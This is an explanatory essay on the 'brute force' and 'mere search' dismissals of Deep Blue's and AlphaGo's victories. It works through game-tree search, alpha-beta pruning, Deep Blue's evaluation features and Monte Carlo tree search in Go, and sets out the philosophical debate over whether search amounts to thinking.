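# "Brute force" and "mere search": how the chess and Go victories of computers were discounted, from Deep Blue to AlphaGo

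## How a computer chooses a move, and the matches that started the argument

Commentators have used the labels "brute force" and "mere search" to discount computers' victories over the best human players of chess and Go. In May 1997 IBM's chess machine Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion. In March 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in history. Many people replied that the machines had only calculated, running through a great many moves without understanding anything about the game. Some concluded that the wins were a poor guide to what computers would do next.

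Judging that reply requires some knowledge of how such programs choose a move. The basic method is much older than either machine. Shannon (1950) worked it out on paper at Bell Telephone Laboratories in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, before any computer had played a full game.

### Looking ahead

A game tree starts from a position and has a branch for each legal move. From the end of each branch comes another for each legal reply, and so on, so the tree contains every line of play that can follow from the starting position. One move by one player is a ply, so what chess players call a move, White's turn and then Black's, is two plies. The average number of legal moves in a position is the branching factor. The positions where the tree stops are its leaves.

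Suppose each leaf has a score, high if the position is good for White and low if it is good for Black. Black chooses every second move, so White cannot simply aim for the highest score. Under the minimax rule, White assumes that Black will always pick the reply with the lowest score, and chooses the move whose lowest score is highest. Shannon illustrated this with a two-ply tree, with three moves for White and three replies to each. The leaf scores below are invented, but the worst cases in the last column are Shannon's.

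| White's move | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Worst case for White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | +1 | +5 | +1 |
| B | +9 | −7 | +2 | −7 |
| C | 0 | −6 | +4 | −6 |

Move B can lead to the best leaf in the tree, +9, but Black will choose the reply that leads to −7 instead. Move C comes to −6 in the same way. Move A guarantees at least +1, so White plays A. In symbols, White picks the move *i* that maximises the minimum, over Black's replies *j*, of the score *f*(*i*, *j*). A deeper tree only adds more alternating layers of maximum and minimum, worked backwards from the leaves to the position on the board.

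If the leaves are finished games, their scores are the actual results (win, draw or loss), and minimax gives perfect play. Chess and Go have no dice or hidden cards, so every position has one of these results as its true value, even if no one can find it.

### Scoring an unfinished game

In practice the search stops long before checkmate, so the program scores the unfinished position with a rule called the evaluation function. Shannon gave a crude example. A queen counts 9, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1. Each doubled, backward or isolated pawn (three kinds of weak pawn) subtracts half a point, and each available legal move adds a tenth. The king counts 200, more than everything else combined, so that checkmate outweighs any other gain. The score is White's total minus Black's.

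Suppose White has a rook where Black has a knight, but is a pawn down, has one more doubled pawn than Black, and has 34 legal moves to Black's 29. The score is 5 − 3 − 1 − 0.5 + 0.5 = +1, as if White were one pawn ahead. Shannon acknowledged that the two small coefficients were guesses and that maxims of this sort hold only statistically. Deep Blue's evaluation function in 1997 also scored positions, using over 8,000 features.

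A formula like this gives badly wrong scores in the middle of an exchange. If White has just captured Black's queen and Black is about to recapture, White is a queen ahead for one ply, and the formula returns +9 for what may be a level game. Shannon proposed following the captures until the position is quiet and scoring it there. He thought human players did much the same.

Search and evaluation can to some extent replace each other. In Nim, where players take matches from piles, a short binary calculation on the pile sizes shows who is winning. A machine with this exact evaluation function can play perfectly by searching only one ply ahead. At the other extreme, a machine that could follow every line of chess to its end would need only the rules and no chess judgement. Real chess and Go programs fall somewhere between these extremes, and much of the later argument is about where they fall.

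### Why no machine can finish the tree

A game with *b* legal moves per position that lasts *d* plies has roughly *b* to the power *d* lines of play. Allis's (1994) doctoral thesis, *Searching for Solutions in Games and Artificial Intelligence*, covers fifteen games and gives the estimates that later writers on chess and Go have often used.

| Game | Moves per position | Length in plies | Lines of play |
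|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | 2.8 | 70 | 10³¹ |
| Othello | 10 | 58 | 10⁵⁸ |
| Chess | 35 | 80 | 10¹²³ |
| Go | 250 | 150 | 10³⁶⁰ |

In Go, players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossing points of a 19 by 19 grid, trying to surround territory. Go's figures are so large because the grid has 361 of these points and almost any empty one is a legal move.

Deep Blue's speed gives a sense of these numbers. In its longer searches during the 1997 match it averaged 126 million positions a second, according to its builders Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), in *Deep Blue*. At that rate, 10¹²³ lines of chess would take more than 10¹⁰⁷ years, and Go about 10³⁴⁴. A machine a trillion times faster would take only twelve off each exponent. Shannon did a similar sum in 1950, with 30 legal moves and a game of 40 moves a side, and got 10¹²⁰ variations. A machine checking one per microsecond,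 he wrote, would need over 10⁹⁰ years for its first move. (His own figures actually give about 10¹⁰⁶.)

A machine also cannot look up the right move in a table of all positions, because there are too many. Shannon estimated that chess has roughly 10⁴³ positions, and Allis thought 10⁵⁰ was closer. Go has at most about 10¹⁷², since each of its 361 points is empty or holds a black or white stone.

A game tree too large to search completely rules out perfect play by search alone, but a computer can still beat human champions because they do not play perfectly either. In 1994 Allis saw almost no chance of anyone solving Othello soon, yet several programs were already clearly stronger than the best human players.

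*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), the paper that introduced AlphaGo, describes two ways to cut the tree down. A program can reduce the depth by stopping early and evaluating the position, or reduce the breadth by concentrating on the moves most likely to be worth playing. Reducing the depth works better in chess than in Go. A complete tree of six plies has about 1.8 billion leaves in chess, which would take Deep Blue some fifteen seconds at its average speed. In Go it has about 240 trillion, which would take three weeks at the same speed. (Chess programs search much deeper than this suggests, because they can prove many lines irrelevant without examining them.) Go also lacked an evaluation method as handy as counting pieces. According to the paper, researchers before AlphaGo believed that a good evaluation function for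 the game was out of reach.

### Ratings and results

Chess has long had a numerical measure of strength, the Elo rating, which made it easy to track the machines' progress. Only the difference between two ratings is meaningful, and it gives the expected score, with a win counting as one point and a draw as half. Under the regulations of the international chess federation, FIDE (2023), players with equal ratings are expected to score 50% of the points, a player rated 200 points higher 76%, and one rated 400 points higher 92%. After each game, a player's rating changes in proportion to the difference between the actual and expected scores. A grandmaster rated 2600 who plays an opponent rated 2400 gains 2.4 points for a win and loses 7.6 for a defeat. Silver and colleagues rated Go programs on a similar scale, where a 230-point lead means a 79% chance of winning.

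Deep Thought, the forerunner of Deep Blue, had a rating of about 2550 on this scale when Allis wrote, which would have placed it between 100th and 150th in the world. The rating depends only on results, so two players who find their moves in entirely different ways can have the same rating. Even a very high rating therefore could not show whether a machine thinks.

Kasparov and Deep Blue first played a six-game match in February 1996. The score was level after four games, and Kasparov won the last two to take the match 4–2. IBM's team then more than doubled the number of chess chips and redesigned the evaluation function, and Deep Blue won the rematch in May 1997 by 3.5–2.5.

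AlphaGo played its first formal match against a professional on 5–9 October 2015. Its opponent, Fan Hui, was the European champion and a professional of the second *dan* (professional grades run from one to nine). AlphaGo won 5–0, becoming the first program to beat a professional on the full board without a handicap. Lee Sedol, a ninth *dan* with 18 international titles, was a far stronger opponent, and before their match in Seoul he predicted that he would win in a landslide. AlphaGo beat him 4–1 between 9 and 15 March 2016, losing only the fourth game, according to Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*.

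AlphaGo beat Lee by a wider margin than Deep Blue beat Kasparov. Deep Blue scored 58% in 1997, which corresponds to a lead of about 57 rating points in FIDE's conversion table, and reversing the result of one decisive game would have given Kasparov the match. AlphaGo's 80% against Lee corresponds to a lead of about 240 points. Both estimates are rough because each match lasted only five or six games. Still, the 1997 match is decent evidence that Deep Blue could compete with the world champion, but weak evidence that it was the better player.

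### Chess as a test of thought

The matches mattered more because people already treated chess as a measure of the mind. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who wrote one of the early chess programs, gave the classic statement of this view in *Chess-Playing Programs and the Problem of Complexity* (1958). They argued that chess is the intellectual game par excellence. It involves no chance, and its positions are too complex for either player to understand completely, yet open enough to analysis that each can hope to outthink the other. Anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor".

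That conclusion also assumes that a machine could play chess well only by doing something like what good human players do. This was a reasonable guess in 1958, because people play chess by thinking and nobody had seen it played well in any other way. But if a machine can win by other means, its victory shows that chess does not require the core of human intellect, and leaves open whether the machine has any of it.

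Shannon had seen the difficulty eight years earlier. He chose chess partly because people generally believe that skilful play requires thinking. He wrote that if a machine played well, we would have to either admit that mechanised thinking is possible or restrict our concept of thinking further, but he did not say which he preferred.

Shannon also discussed Maelzel's Automaton, an earlier supposed chess-playing machine that toured as a public exhibit with a human player hidden inside. Edgar Allan Poe worked out that it was a fraud, partly because it sometimes lost and he assumed a true machine would always win. Shannon called this a non sequitur, since a machine that wins occasionally is far easier to design than one that wins every time. After 1997, sceptics had to explain why a machine's winning was not a sign of a human mind.

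### Two claims in one verdict

People who say a computer "only searched" are usually making two claims at once. One is that a program that wins by search does not think or understand. The other is that its win tells us little about what machines will later be able to do. People tend to treat the first claim as if it proved the second.

The two claims need different evidence, though. Anyone can test the claim about the future by waiting, but the claim about thought depends on what thinking is and on what happens inside the program, so later events may never refute it.

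The example of a chess machine shows that a person can hold either claim without the other. Someone could take the second of Shannon's options and decide that if a machine can play good chess, then good chess does not require thinking. That person accepts the claim about thought, but can also accept Shannon's forecast, in the same paper, that related machines would soon be able to translate languages, route telephone calls, orchestrate melodies and carry out logical deductions.

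John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, leaned toward the opposite view. In a retrospective remark quoted in Chessprogramming Wiki's *Herbert Simon*, he acknowledged that chess programs "catch some of the human chess playing abilities", but added that they rely on the limited effective branching of the chess tree. Someone who accepts both points can credit Deep Blue with some of a grandmaster's abilities and still expect its methods to fail in a game with 250 possible moves per position.

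## What "brute force" means, and whether Deep Blue fits it

The claim about thought and the claim about the future both usually start from the idea that the program won by brute force. People use this phrase in at least four senses.

| Sense | What the program does |
|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | Follows every line of play to the end of the game |
| Full-width search | Considers every legal move down to a set depth, except those it has proved irrelevant, and scores the positions it reaches |
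| Speed over knowledge | Owes its strength more to the number of positions it examines than to what it can tell about each one |
| Knowledge-free search | Uses nothing about the game except the rules |

A program can fit one of these descriptions and none of the others, but writers easily switch from one to another. Chessprogramming wiki's *Brute-Force* first defines the term as an exhaustive search through all possible candidates, then applies it to chess programs that search every move to a limited depth, which requires far less searching. A program's design shows whether its search is exhaustive or full-width. It is much harder to establish whether the program's strength comes more from speed than from knowledge, because that is a question about causes.

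### Shannon's two strategies

Shannon's 1950 paper distinguished type A programs, which search every variation to a fixed depth and choose a move by minimax, from type B programs, which search only selected moves. He expected type A programs to be slow and weak. Three moves by each side produce about a billion positions, so a machine that scored one per microsecond (very optimistic at the time) would need more than 16 minutes for each move. It would also stop searching at that depth even if a king were in check.

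Human masters search very differently. Shannon cited experiments by the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot, who showed positions to chess masters and asked them to think aloud. In one session the master considered 16 variations, none longer than four and a half moves, for a total of 44 positions.

A type B program comes closer to this with two extra rules. The first determines when a position is quiet enough to score, which it is not, for instance, while a piece is attacked by a less valuable one. Under this rule, a line runs for at least two moves and at most ten. The second rates how worthwhile each move is to explore, giving high ratings to checks, captures and attacks. The required rating rises as the line gets longer, so the program considers all of its own first moves but only the more forceful continuations.

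Later writers often reserve "brute force" for type A, as *The Historical Development of Computer Chess and its Impact on Artificial Intelligence* does, but Shannon himself used the phrase for type B. He wrote that even with both improvements, the strategy seemed to rely too much on "brute force" calculation. It played like a beginner who knows some principles and has tremendous energy and accuracy but no experience. A master recognises hundreds or perhaps thousands of standard situations, and these direct the calculation. Shannon was objecting to the use of speed in place of knowledge, which can occur in a program however selective its search is. He still thought computers should calculate more than people do, with a little selection added, rather than copy the master, because they are fast and accurate but poor at recognition.

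The first chess programs were type B because their hardware was too slow for a full-width search. Alex Bernstein's program of 1957 ran on an IBM machine that performed about 42,000 operations a second. It evaluated a position using eight questions, picked seven moves based on the answers, and searched four plies. Seven moves at each of four plies give 2,401 final positions, while a full-width search would have about 1.5 million. According to Heath and Allum, the program played at a very elementary level.

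A selective program may discard the best move without examining it. In the 1970s Chess 4.5, a program from Northwestern University, showed that full-width search was a workable alternative, and others followed. The program Blitz began as a selective searcher and switched when its programmers got access to a Cray supercomputer. Marsland (1991) explains in *Computer Chess and Search* that the time saved by discarding moves was often not worth the risk. At the 1980 world computer championship Belle, a machine built for fast search, won a playoff against Chaos, one of the few selective programs left. Marsland thought this was perhaps the best evidence yet that deeper search more than makes up for an apparent lack of knowledge. One playoff is weak evidence, but the field as a whole had moved the same way. Marsland added that many artificial intelligence researchers still found the idea hard to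 accept.

### Alpha-beta pruning

Full-width search became practical largely because of alpha-beta pruning, a method from the 1950s that gets the same answer while examining far fewer positions. It works because a player needs only one good reply to refute a bad move. Hsu (1999), who designed Deep Blue's chips, gives the example of a move that leaves the queen open to capture. Once the program has found the capture and checked that the side losing the queen has no adequate answer, it can ignore the opponent's other replies, since they could only show that the move is even worse.

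Shannon's two-ply tree from the previous section shows the saving. The program scores all three replies to A and finds that A guarantees White +1. The first reply to B scores +9 and the second −7. Black can now hold B to −7 or lower, so White will not play it, and the program skips the third reply. The program rejects C after one reply, which scores 0, already below +1. It has scored six positions instead of nine and still chooses A. It does not calculate C's worst case, −6, but this does not affect the choice.

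The saving depends on the order in which the program tries the moves. If it had started with the −7 reply to B, it would have needed only five positions. In the worst order it saves nothing. Marsland gives the number of final positions when the program always tries the best move first, for a tree with *W* moves at each position and a depth of *D* plies:

*W*^⌈*D*/2⌉ + *W*^⌊*D*/2⌋ − 1

The brackets round *D*/2 up in the first term and down in the second. With *W* = 3 and *D* = 2, the formula gives 3 + 3 − 1 = 5, as in the example. The exponent is roughly halved, so a program can search about twice as deep with the same amount of computation.

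To get close to this ideal, programmers have the program try captures first, or retry a move that has just refuted something similar. They also have it run a one-ply search, then a two-ply search and so on, starting each with the best line from the previous search. Heath and Allum report estimates that Belle examined 2.2 times as many positions as the minimum, and a later program, Zugzwang, only 1.2 times. Proving that a pruned move is irrelevant takes no chess knowledge beyond the scores, but finding the proof quickly does take some.

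In a three-minute search, Deep Blue reached a full-width depth of 12.2 plies on average. With 35 moves per position, a complete tree of that depth has about 7 × 10¹⁸ lines, which would have taken the machine some 1,700 years. With perfect ordering, alpha-beta needs about 3.7 billion final positions for 12 plies and, by extrapolation, about 5 billion for 12.2. At its average speed of 126 million positions a second, Deep Blue examined about 23 billion in three minutes. This is several times the minimum, but only one position for every 300 million lines in the complete tree. Without pruning, the same 23 billion positions would not have completed a seventh ply. (Other accounts give Deep Blue 18 billion, 36 billion or close to 40 billion positions per move. The differences mostly come from assuming a speed of 100 or 200 million a second.)

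Chess programmers disagree about whether a search with pruning still counts as brute force. In 1993 Hsu wrote a newsgroup post, listed on the Chessprogramming wiki, titled "alpha-beta pruning != brute force" ("!=" means "does not equal"). But in his 1999 article he wrote of a "12-ply brute-force search". In *New Search Method(s)*, a thread on the chess programming forum TalkChess, one participant called alpha-beta with the usual modern additions far from brute force, while another thought brute force was a very fair label for it.

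Both sides are partly right. Plain alpha-beta is still full-width search in the sense that it discards a move only when the move has been refuted, never because it looks bad, and it chooses the same move as a complete search to the same depth, or one of equal value. But it looks at only one line in 300 million, so it is not brute force if that means examining everything.

### How Deep Blue searched

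Deep Blue in 1997 was an IBM supercomputer with 30 processors and 480 chess chips, 16 to each processor. Each chip could generate moves, search a few plies and score positions on its own, at 2 to 2.5 million positions a second. In a 12-ply search, one processor handled the first four plies, all 30 shared the next four, and the chips finished the last four. According to Hsu, the processors handled under 1% of the positions but controlled about two thirds of the depth. The team could therefore make the processors' part of the search as selective as it liked without slowing the machine down.

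Deep Blue did not search exhaustively, except in endgames with few pieces. It had databases covering every position with five or fewer pieces, counting kings and pawns, and some positions with six. Other people had already worked these positions out exhaustively, and Deep Blue could look up whether a position was lost. In the 1997 match, only the fourth game came close to needing the databases, and even there the chips' own endgame patterns would have been enough.

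Deep Blue's search was only partly full-width. It explored all move sequences to a reasonable minimum depth, which Campbell and colleagues called "insurance" against simple errors. Beyond that depth, they wanted the search to be "highly non-uniform". Their earlier machine, Deep Thought, had lost a correspondence match to a strong human player, Mike Valvo, who had clearly looked much further ahead in the lines that mattered. The team concluded that no uniform search, however fast, would reach as deep as a strong player can calculate.

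Deep Blue searched deeper along forcing lines, where one side makes a threat and the other has few sensible replies. Following every such line to its end would have made the search too large, so the program gave each side credit for forcing exchanges, measured in quarters of a ply, and extended the search only when a side had more than two plies' worth. It gave credit when one move was much better than all the alternatives, when a player had only one legal reply, or when a player who passed would quickly lose something. With a credit of 2.5 the program searched one ply deeper, and with 3.25 it searched two plies deeper. A single check therefore changed little, while a series of checks and threats made the search much deeper.

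These extra searches reduced the full-width depth by about two plies, but the longest lines in a 12-ply search could reach an estimated 40 plies, or 20 moves by each side. Shannon had put the limit of a world champion's combinations at 15 or 20 moves.

In Shannon's terms, Deep Blue was a type A program for roughly the first 12 plies and a type B program after that. Campbell and colleagues write that they aimed to use its "tremendous raw searching power" to make the search more selective. Calling the machine brute force because of its speed overlooks that a good part of the speed was for searching selectively.

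### Chess knowledge in the machine

Deep Blue contained a great deal of chess knowledge. The designers' account of one group of its 8,000 evaluation features, rooks on files, gives an idea of how detailed that knowledge was.

A file is a column of the board, and a rook is usually stronger on a file with no pawns in its way. For each file the chip checked:

- whether an enemy pawn stood on it, and how well protected that pawn was;
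- if there was no enemy pawn, whether enemy pieces blocked the file or guarded its far end;
- whether one of the player's own pawns stood on it;
- how many rooks the player had there that were not stuck behind their own pawns;
- how close the file was to the centre.

The chip looked up a value for the combination, and added more if the file was near the enemy king. This king-safety bonus shrank as pieces left the board, which favored exchanging pieces when the machine's own king was less safe than its opponent's. As a further refinement, a rook behind a pawn that might soon capture an enemy pawn, and so open the file, got about half the value of an open file. According to Campbell and colleagues, this refinement was critically important in the second game of the 1997 match, which Deep Blue won.

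The machine also used knowledge from outside the evaluation function. Grandmasters, chiefly Joel Benjamin, put together a book of about 4,000 opening positions. Deep Blue also drew on a database of 700,000 grandmaster games. It gave each move a bonus of up to half a pawn, based on how often grandmasters had played it, how strong those players were, how they had fared and whether commentators had praised the move. When one move had a far larger bonus than the rest, Deep Blue could play it without searching.

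People supplied nearly all of this knowledge. The team chose and adjusted most of the features and weights by hand, and used automatic methods in only two places. Using one of them, the team found that its hand-set weights for the pawns sheltering a king were systematically too low, and raised them before the 1997 match.

### Speed or knowledge

It is harder to say whether Deep Blue owed more to its speed than to this knowledge. *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997), published three months after the match, contains opposite answers in its two halves. Yasser Seirawan, an American grandmaster, attributed the victory to "brute calculating ability". Herbert Simon, a co-author of the 1958 paper that had called chess the intellectual game par excellence, and the computer scientist Toshinori Munakata credited chess knowledge with most of the machine's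 improvement since 1996.

IBM's figures support Seirawan's view. *So IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov*, a July 1997 article in the computer magazine *BYTE*, reports an IBM estimate that a player like Kasparov evaluates about three moves a second, or 540 in three minutes. After its machine lost to Kasparov in 1996, IBM's team was fairly certain that the machine needed to consider 36 billion moves in the same time. At three moves a second, Kasparov would need about 380 years to evaluate that many.

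Deep Blue's strength depended heavily on its speed. If it had been limited to 540 positions per move, about as many as Kasparov examined, it could not have completed even a three-ply search, which takes 1,259 positions with perfectly ordered alpha-beta. It would still have had all its 8,000 features, but with hardly any lookahead it could not have played anything like the world championship chess that Kasparov did.

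IBM's publicity encouraged people to think that Deep Blue had won without artificial intelligence. Korf (1997) notes in *Does Deep-Blue use AI?* that IBM stated on its website that it did not. Korf, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, replied that alpha-beta search with an approximate evaluation function was a classic product of artificial intelligence research. He agreed that Deep Blue did not imitate human thinking, but thought IBM had confused such imitation with artificial intelligence.

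Simon and Munakata argued that speed alone did not explain Deep Blue's improvement between the 1996 and 1997 matches. The machine had become about twice as fast. They estimated that pruning and selective search left four or five branches at each ply, so doubling the speed would deepen the search by at most about half a ply. Yet Kasparov and the grandmasters watching saw a qualitative change in its play, especially in how it handled different kinds of position. This is a good argument about the improvement, but it does not explain how the 1996 machine was already level with Kasparov after four games.

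The designers' choices support Simon and Munakata. Campbell and colleagues decided after the first match that the search was good enough, and spent the "vast majority" of their time on the new evaluation function. They added many of its new features in response to specific problems in the 1996 games or in practice games against Benjamin. They left the code that divided the search among the processors largely untouched, although indirect evidence suggested that it ran at only about 8 to 12% of its ideal efficiency. Hsu thought further software work could have made the machine two to four times faster. He wrote that chess knowledge came first for the new chip and "speed would be second".

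Hsu also describes something close to a test of knowledge at equal speed. In early 1997 a hardware fault slowed a single chip to about the speed of the fastest commercial chess program on a personal computer. The chip still won all ten games it played against two of the leading commercial programs. It had no advantage in speed, so its wins must have come from its evaluation and the way it searched. Hsu warned that the result was weak evidence of its strength against people, because the chip kept exploiting the same weaknesses in its opponents.

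Other tests suggest that the full machine had more speed than it needed. Deep Blue Jr., a version with 24 chips and about a fifth of the speed, scored better than three to one against the grandmasters who worked on the project. Hsu estimated its rating at over 2700, among the ten best players in the world. These were practice games, so the estimate is rough.

Experience with other programs also showed that speed alone was not enough. In 1984 David Levy, an international master, beat Cray Blitz 4–0. The two were of comparable strength, but Levy knew the typical weaknesses of computer play. Chinook, a checkers program with deep search and large endgame databases, lost a 1992 world championship match to Marion Tinsley by four wins to two. In *A Re-examination of Brute-Force Search* (1993), Schaeffer, Lu and colleagues, who built Chinook, concluded that the brute-force techniques of the time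 would not be enough on their own to beat human champions at games as complex as checkers.

Deep Blue needed both speed and chess knowledge. It could not have competed with Kasparov without searching vastly more positions than he did, so "speed over knowledge" fairly describes how it differed from a human player, but not how it differed from other chess computers or what its builders did to win the second match. Measuring directly how much the knowledge contributed would require a match between Deep Blue and an equally fast copy that used only Shannon's crude formula, and IBM retired the machine after 1997.

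### Go programs with almost no knowledge

The Go programs of 2006 to 2014 are harder to classify, because they had far less knowledge than Deep Blue but searched far more selectively. They used Monte Carlo tree search, which replaces the evaluation function with statistics from simulated games.

On 22 August 2009 one of these programs, Fuego, became the first program to beat one of the world's top Go players without a handicap, defeating Chou Chun-hsun on a small board of 9 by 9 lines. Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto, who helped to develop Fuego at the University of Alberta, describe it in *Go-bot, go* (2014) as a "know-nothing machine". It chose its moves through random play and statistics, and it had no better grasp of strategy than its opponent.

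To judge a position, such a program plays random legal moves for both sides until the game ends, and does this again and again. If random games after one move end in a win 73% of the time, and after another move 54% of the time, the first move looks better. The program also builds a game tree as it goes, repeating four steps:

1. It starts from the position on the board and moves down the tree, choosing a branch at each point, until it reaches a leaf.
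2. From the leaf it plays random moves for both sides to the end of the game.
3. It records the result as a win or loss for the leaf and for every position on the path back to the top. It then forgets the random moves.
4. It adds a new leaf to the tree.

The choice of branches in the first step has to balance two aims. The program should spend most of its time on promising moves, but it should also return to moves with few simulations, whose results might be bad luck. One common rule, in simplified form, gives each move the score

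*w*/*n* + √(ln *N* / *n*)

where *w* is the number of wins in *n* simulations of that move, *N* is the total number of simulations and ln is the natural logarithm. The first part is the move's success rate. The second part is a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as the program tries the move more often and slowly grows while it tries others.

Suppose Black is choosing between moves A and B after four simulations. Black won two of the three that began with A and lost the only one that began with B.

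| Simulations so far | A: wins/tries | B: wins/tries | Score of A | Score of B | Next to try |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2/3 | 0/1 | 1.35 | 1.18 | A |
| 5 | 3/4 | 0/1 | 1.38 | 1.27 | A |
| 6 | 3/5 | 0/1 | 1.20 | 1.34 | B |

The fifth simulation tries A and wins, and the sixth tries A and loses. By then B's bonus has grown enough that the program tries B a second time, although B has never won. The program uses the same rule further down the tree, and at White's turns it counts wins for White. Over many thousands of simulations, it searches the good moves for each side more deeply than the bad ones.

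When time runs out, the program usually plays the move with the most wins, even if another has a higher success rate. Schaeffer and colleagues compare a move that has won 7 of 10 simulations with one that has won 65,000 of 100,000. The first has the higher success rate, but with only ten simulations its standard error is about 14 percentage points, compared with about 0.15 for the second, which is therefore the safer choice.

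By the four senses, Fuego is almost the opposite of Deep Blue. It considered millions of moves per turn, but its search was nowhere near exhaustive on a board with about 10³⁸ possible positions. Each simulation reached the end of a game, which Deep Blue's searches seldom did, but it followed only one random path. The search was not full-width either. Unlike Deep Blue, Fuego did not search every line to a minimum depth. Its tree grew much deeper under promising moves than elsewhere, and the program did not prove that the moves it neglected were bad.

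The description "knowledge-free search" fits Fuego much better, though not perfectly. Schaeffer and colleagues say that it knew nothing beyond the basic rules, but they also describe small pieces of Go knowledge that made programs of this kind stronger. Their group biased the random moves towards capturing stones and saving stones from capture. A program could also store patterns of stones in a 3 by 3 area, each with a suitable reply. Another technique needed no Go knowledge. Whenever a simulation ended in a win, the program gave a small bonus to every point where it had played a stone, regardless of the order of the moves.

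The results were good for programs with so little knowledge. By 2014 the best programs played as well as the best human players on the small board. On the full board, a program called Crazy Stone had beaten a top professional after receiving a four-stone handicap, which put it at the level of a very strong amateur.

A critic could call both Deep Blue and the Go program Fuego brute force, but would be objecting to different things. Deep Blue searched widely and used a great deal of chess knowledge, while Fuego searched narrowly and used hardly any knowledge of Go. Both examined far more positions than a person could, but that does little to explain how either chose a move.

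The difference also affects how well each method works in other games. In the General Game Playing competition, programs receive the rules of an unfamiliar game and must then play it. Deep Blue's 8,000 chess features would have been useless there. Schaeffer and colleagues report that virtually all the programs in recent competitions used some form of Monte Carlo tree search, because it didn't require them to acquire knowledge of each game.

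## The argument that searching is not thinking

Knowing how Deep Blue searched does not settle whether it was thinking. Many people who commented on the matches of 1996 and 1997 were sure that it was not. Their argument, set out in steps, goes roughly like this:

1. Deep Blue wins by searching blindly through an enormous number of moves.
2. A human champion wins by understanding the position.
3. Blind search is not understanding.
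4. So Deep Blue does not think.

The philosopher Tim van Gelder (1997), in *Into the Deep Blue Yonder*, called people who reasoned this way deflationists. They thought the match showed only that enough calculation can sometimes substitute for thought.

The second step explains why anyone had taken good chess as a sign of thought, though the conclusion might seem to follow without it. David Gelernter compared Deep Blue to a calculator in *How Hard Is Chess*, a *Time* article written just before the last game of the 1997 match. People cannot do arithmetic without using their minds, but when a calculator does it, they conclude that arithmetic does not require a mind rather than that the calculator has one.

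This argument shows only that Deep Blue's victory does not prove that it thought. To conclude that it did not think, one must also assume that the machine did nothing but blind search and that blind search could never amount to thinking. Critics disputed both assumptions, and some also doubted that people choose their moves so differently from the machine.

### IBM's disclaimers

IBM supplied some of the best-known support for the first step. McCarty (1997), in *Deep Blue and human intelligence*, copied the company's answers to frequently asked questions to a mailing list the day before the last game. In them, IBM denied that Deep Blue used artificial intelligence, explaining that earlier designs meant to mimic human thinking had not done so very well and that nobody had a formula for intuition. The company said of the machine, "It doesn't think, it reacts," and called it less intelligent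 than the stupidest person.

On another web page, which Chandler Yergin (2005) copied to a computer chess forum, IBM listed ten differences between Kasparov and Deep Blue. It said Kasparov knew a lot about chess and had somewhat less ability to calculate, while Deep Blue had "a small amount of chess knowledge" and enormous calculating power. The machine searched thoroughly, whereas Kasparov searched selectively, and it had no feeling or intuition and could not learn from its opponent. According to the Washington Examiner's *Be Afraid* (1997), when someone asked Joe Hoane, one of Deep Blue's programmers, how much of the work had gone into emulating human thought, he said that none had, and that "we play chess through sheer speed of calculation".

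These statements are weak evidence about how the machine worked, partly because they conflict. In the answers that McCarty copied, IBM said that Deep Blue had more chess information than all but a few masters, and that Kasparov was "playing the ghosts of grandmasters past". The design team had also spent most of its time before the rematch on chess knowledge.

IBM had reasons to play the machine down, too. Van Gelder thought the company did not want people to associate it with HAL, the murderous computer in the film *2001*. Korf thought the term "artificial intelligence" had become tainted, partly because researchers had not kept their early promises. He noticed that IBM was willing to credit expert systems, which apply knowledge collected from human specialists, although these came out of the same field. In its company history, IBM still attributes Deep Blue's strength to brute force, but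 presents the victory as a step towards artificial intelligence that simulates human thinking.

The disclaimers establish that Deep Blue's builders were not trying to copy human thought, but they do not settle whether the machine thought in some other way.

### Was the search blind?

Van Gelder's main reply to the deflationists was that a blind search would have failed, because the number of lines of play grows so fast. A good chess program must ignore nearly all of them, and he argued that it does this with heuristics, rules of thumb that are reliable but not infallible. When looking for a checkmate, for example, it helps to start with the moves that leave the opponent the fewest replies. A computer carries out each instruction blindly, but the instructions can contain a great deal of experience of chess, and van Gelder thought this mattered even more to Deep Blue's strength than its speed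 did.

He was right that the search was not blind, but he gave chess knowledge too much credit. Deep Blue skipped most lines of play by using alpha-beta pruning, which relies on chess knowledge only indirectly.

Herbert Simon was willing to call what Deep Blue did thinking, in a February 1996 New York Times report that also appeared in The Spokesman-Review as *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*. He described human thought as a combination of a great capacity for recognition and an ability to search selectively, and he held that a computer thinks to some degree whenever it has a sense of where to look for an answer. Deep Blue could "spin its wheels" on a colossal scale, but it also evaluated positions in a sophisticated way and could discard useless possibilities. Simon admitted that he had expected selectivity, not brute force, to bring computers level with people, but he still thought Deep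 Blue and human players used the same two ingredients in different proportions.

After the 1997 match, Simon and Munakata credited Deep Blue with three kinds of knowledge that human players also have: a large stock of openings, an ability to estimate the value of positions, and an ability to notice patterns that change what a piece is worth. A bishop, for instance, may be worth more with one arrangement of pawns than with another. They acknowledged that the machine was still far behind people in recognising patterns.

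Human players search far less than Deep Blue did, however. Simon and Munakata thought that a human player almost certainly never examines more than 1,000 branches before a move, except when following known openings. Deep Blue examined about 23 billion positions in three minutes, at least 20 million times as many. A deflationist can fairly reply that such a large difference in degree amounts to a difference in kind.

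Simon's standard for thinking is also very low. Even Bernstein's weak selective program of 1957 had a sense of where to look, so by Simon's definition it was thinking to some degree. Anyone who accepts the definition can say that Deep Blue thought, but that does not distinguish it from much weaker programs.

### What grandmasters know about their own thinking

Psychologists have found some support for the second step, that people win by understanding. *Mind over Machine* (Hoekenga 2007) describes two studies. In 1938 Adriaan de Groot, whose experiments Shannon cited, compared average and strong players with the world's leading grandmasters. The best players analysed no more possibilities than those just below them, but concentrated on the best ones. Neil Charness followed a weak amateur who became one of Canada's leading masters. After nine years the player analysed positions no more extensively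 than at the start, but knew far more about positions and strategy.

Skill at chess seems to depend more on knowledge than on how many lines a player consciously works through. The studies provide less evidence about what happens when a good move occurs to a grandmaster, because de Groot's players, thinking aloud, could report only what they were aware of.
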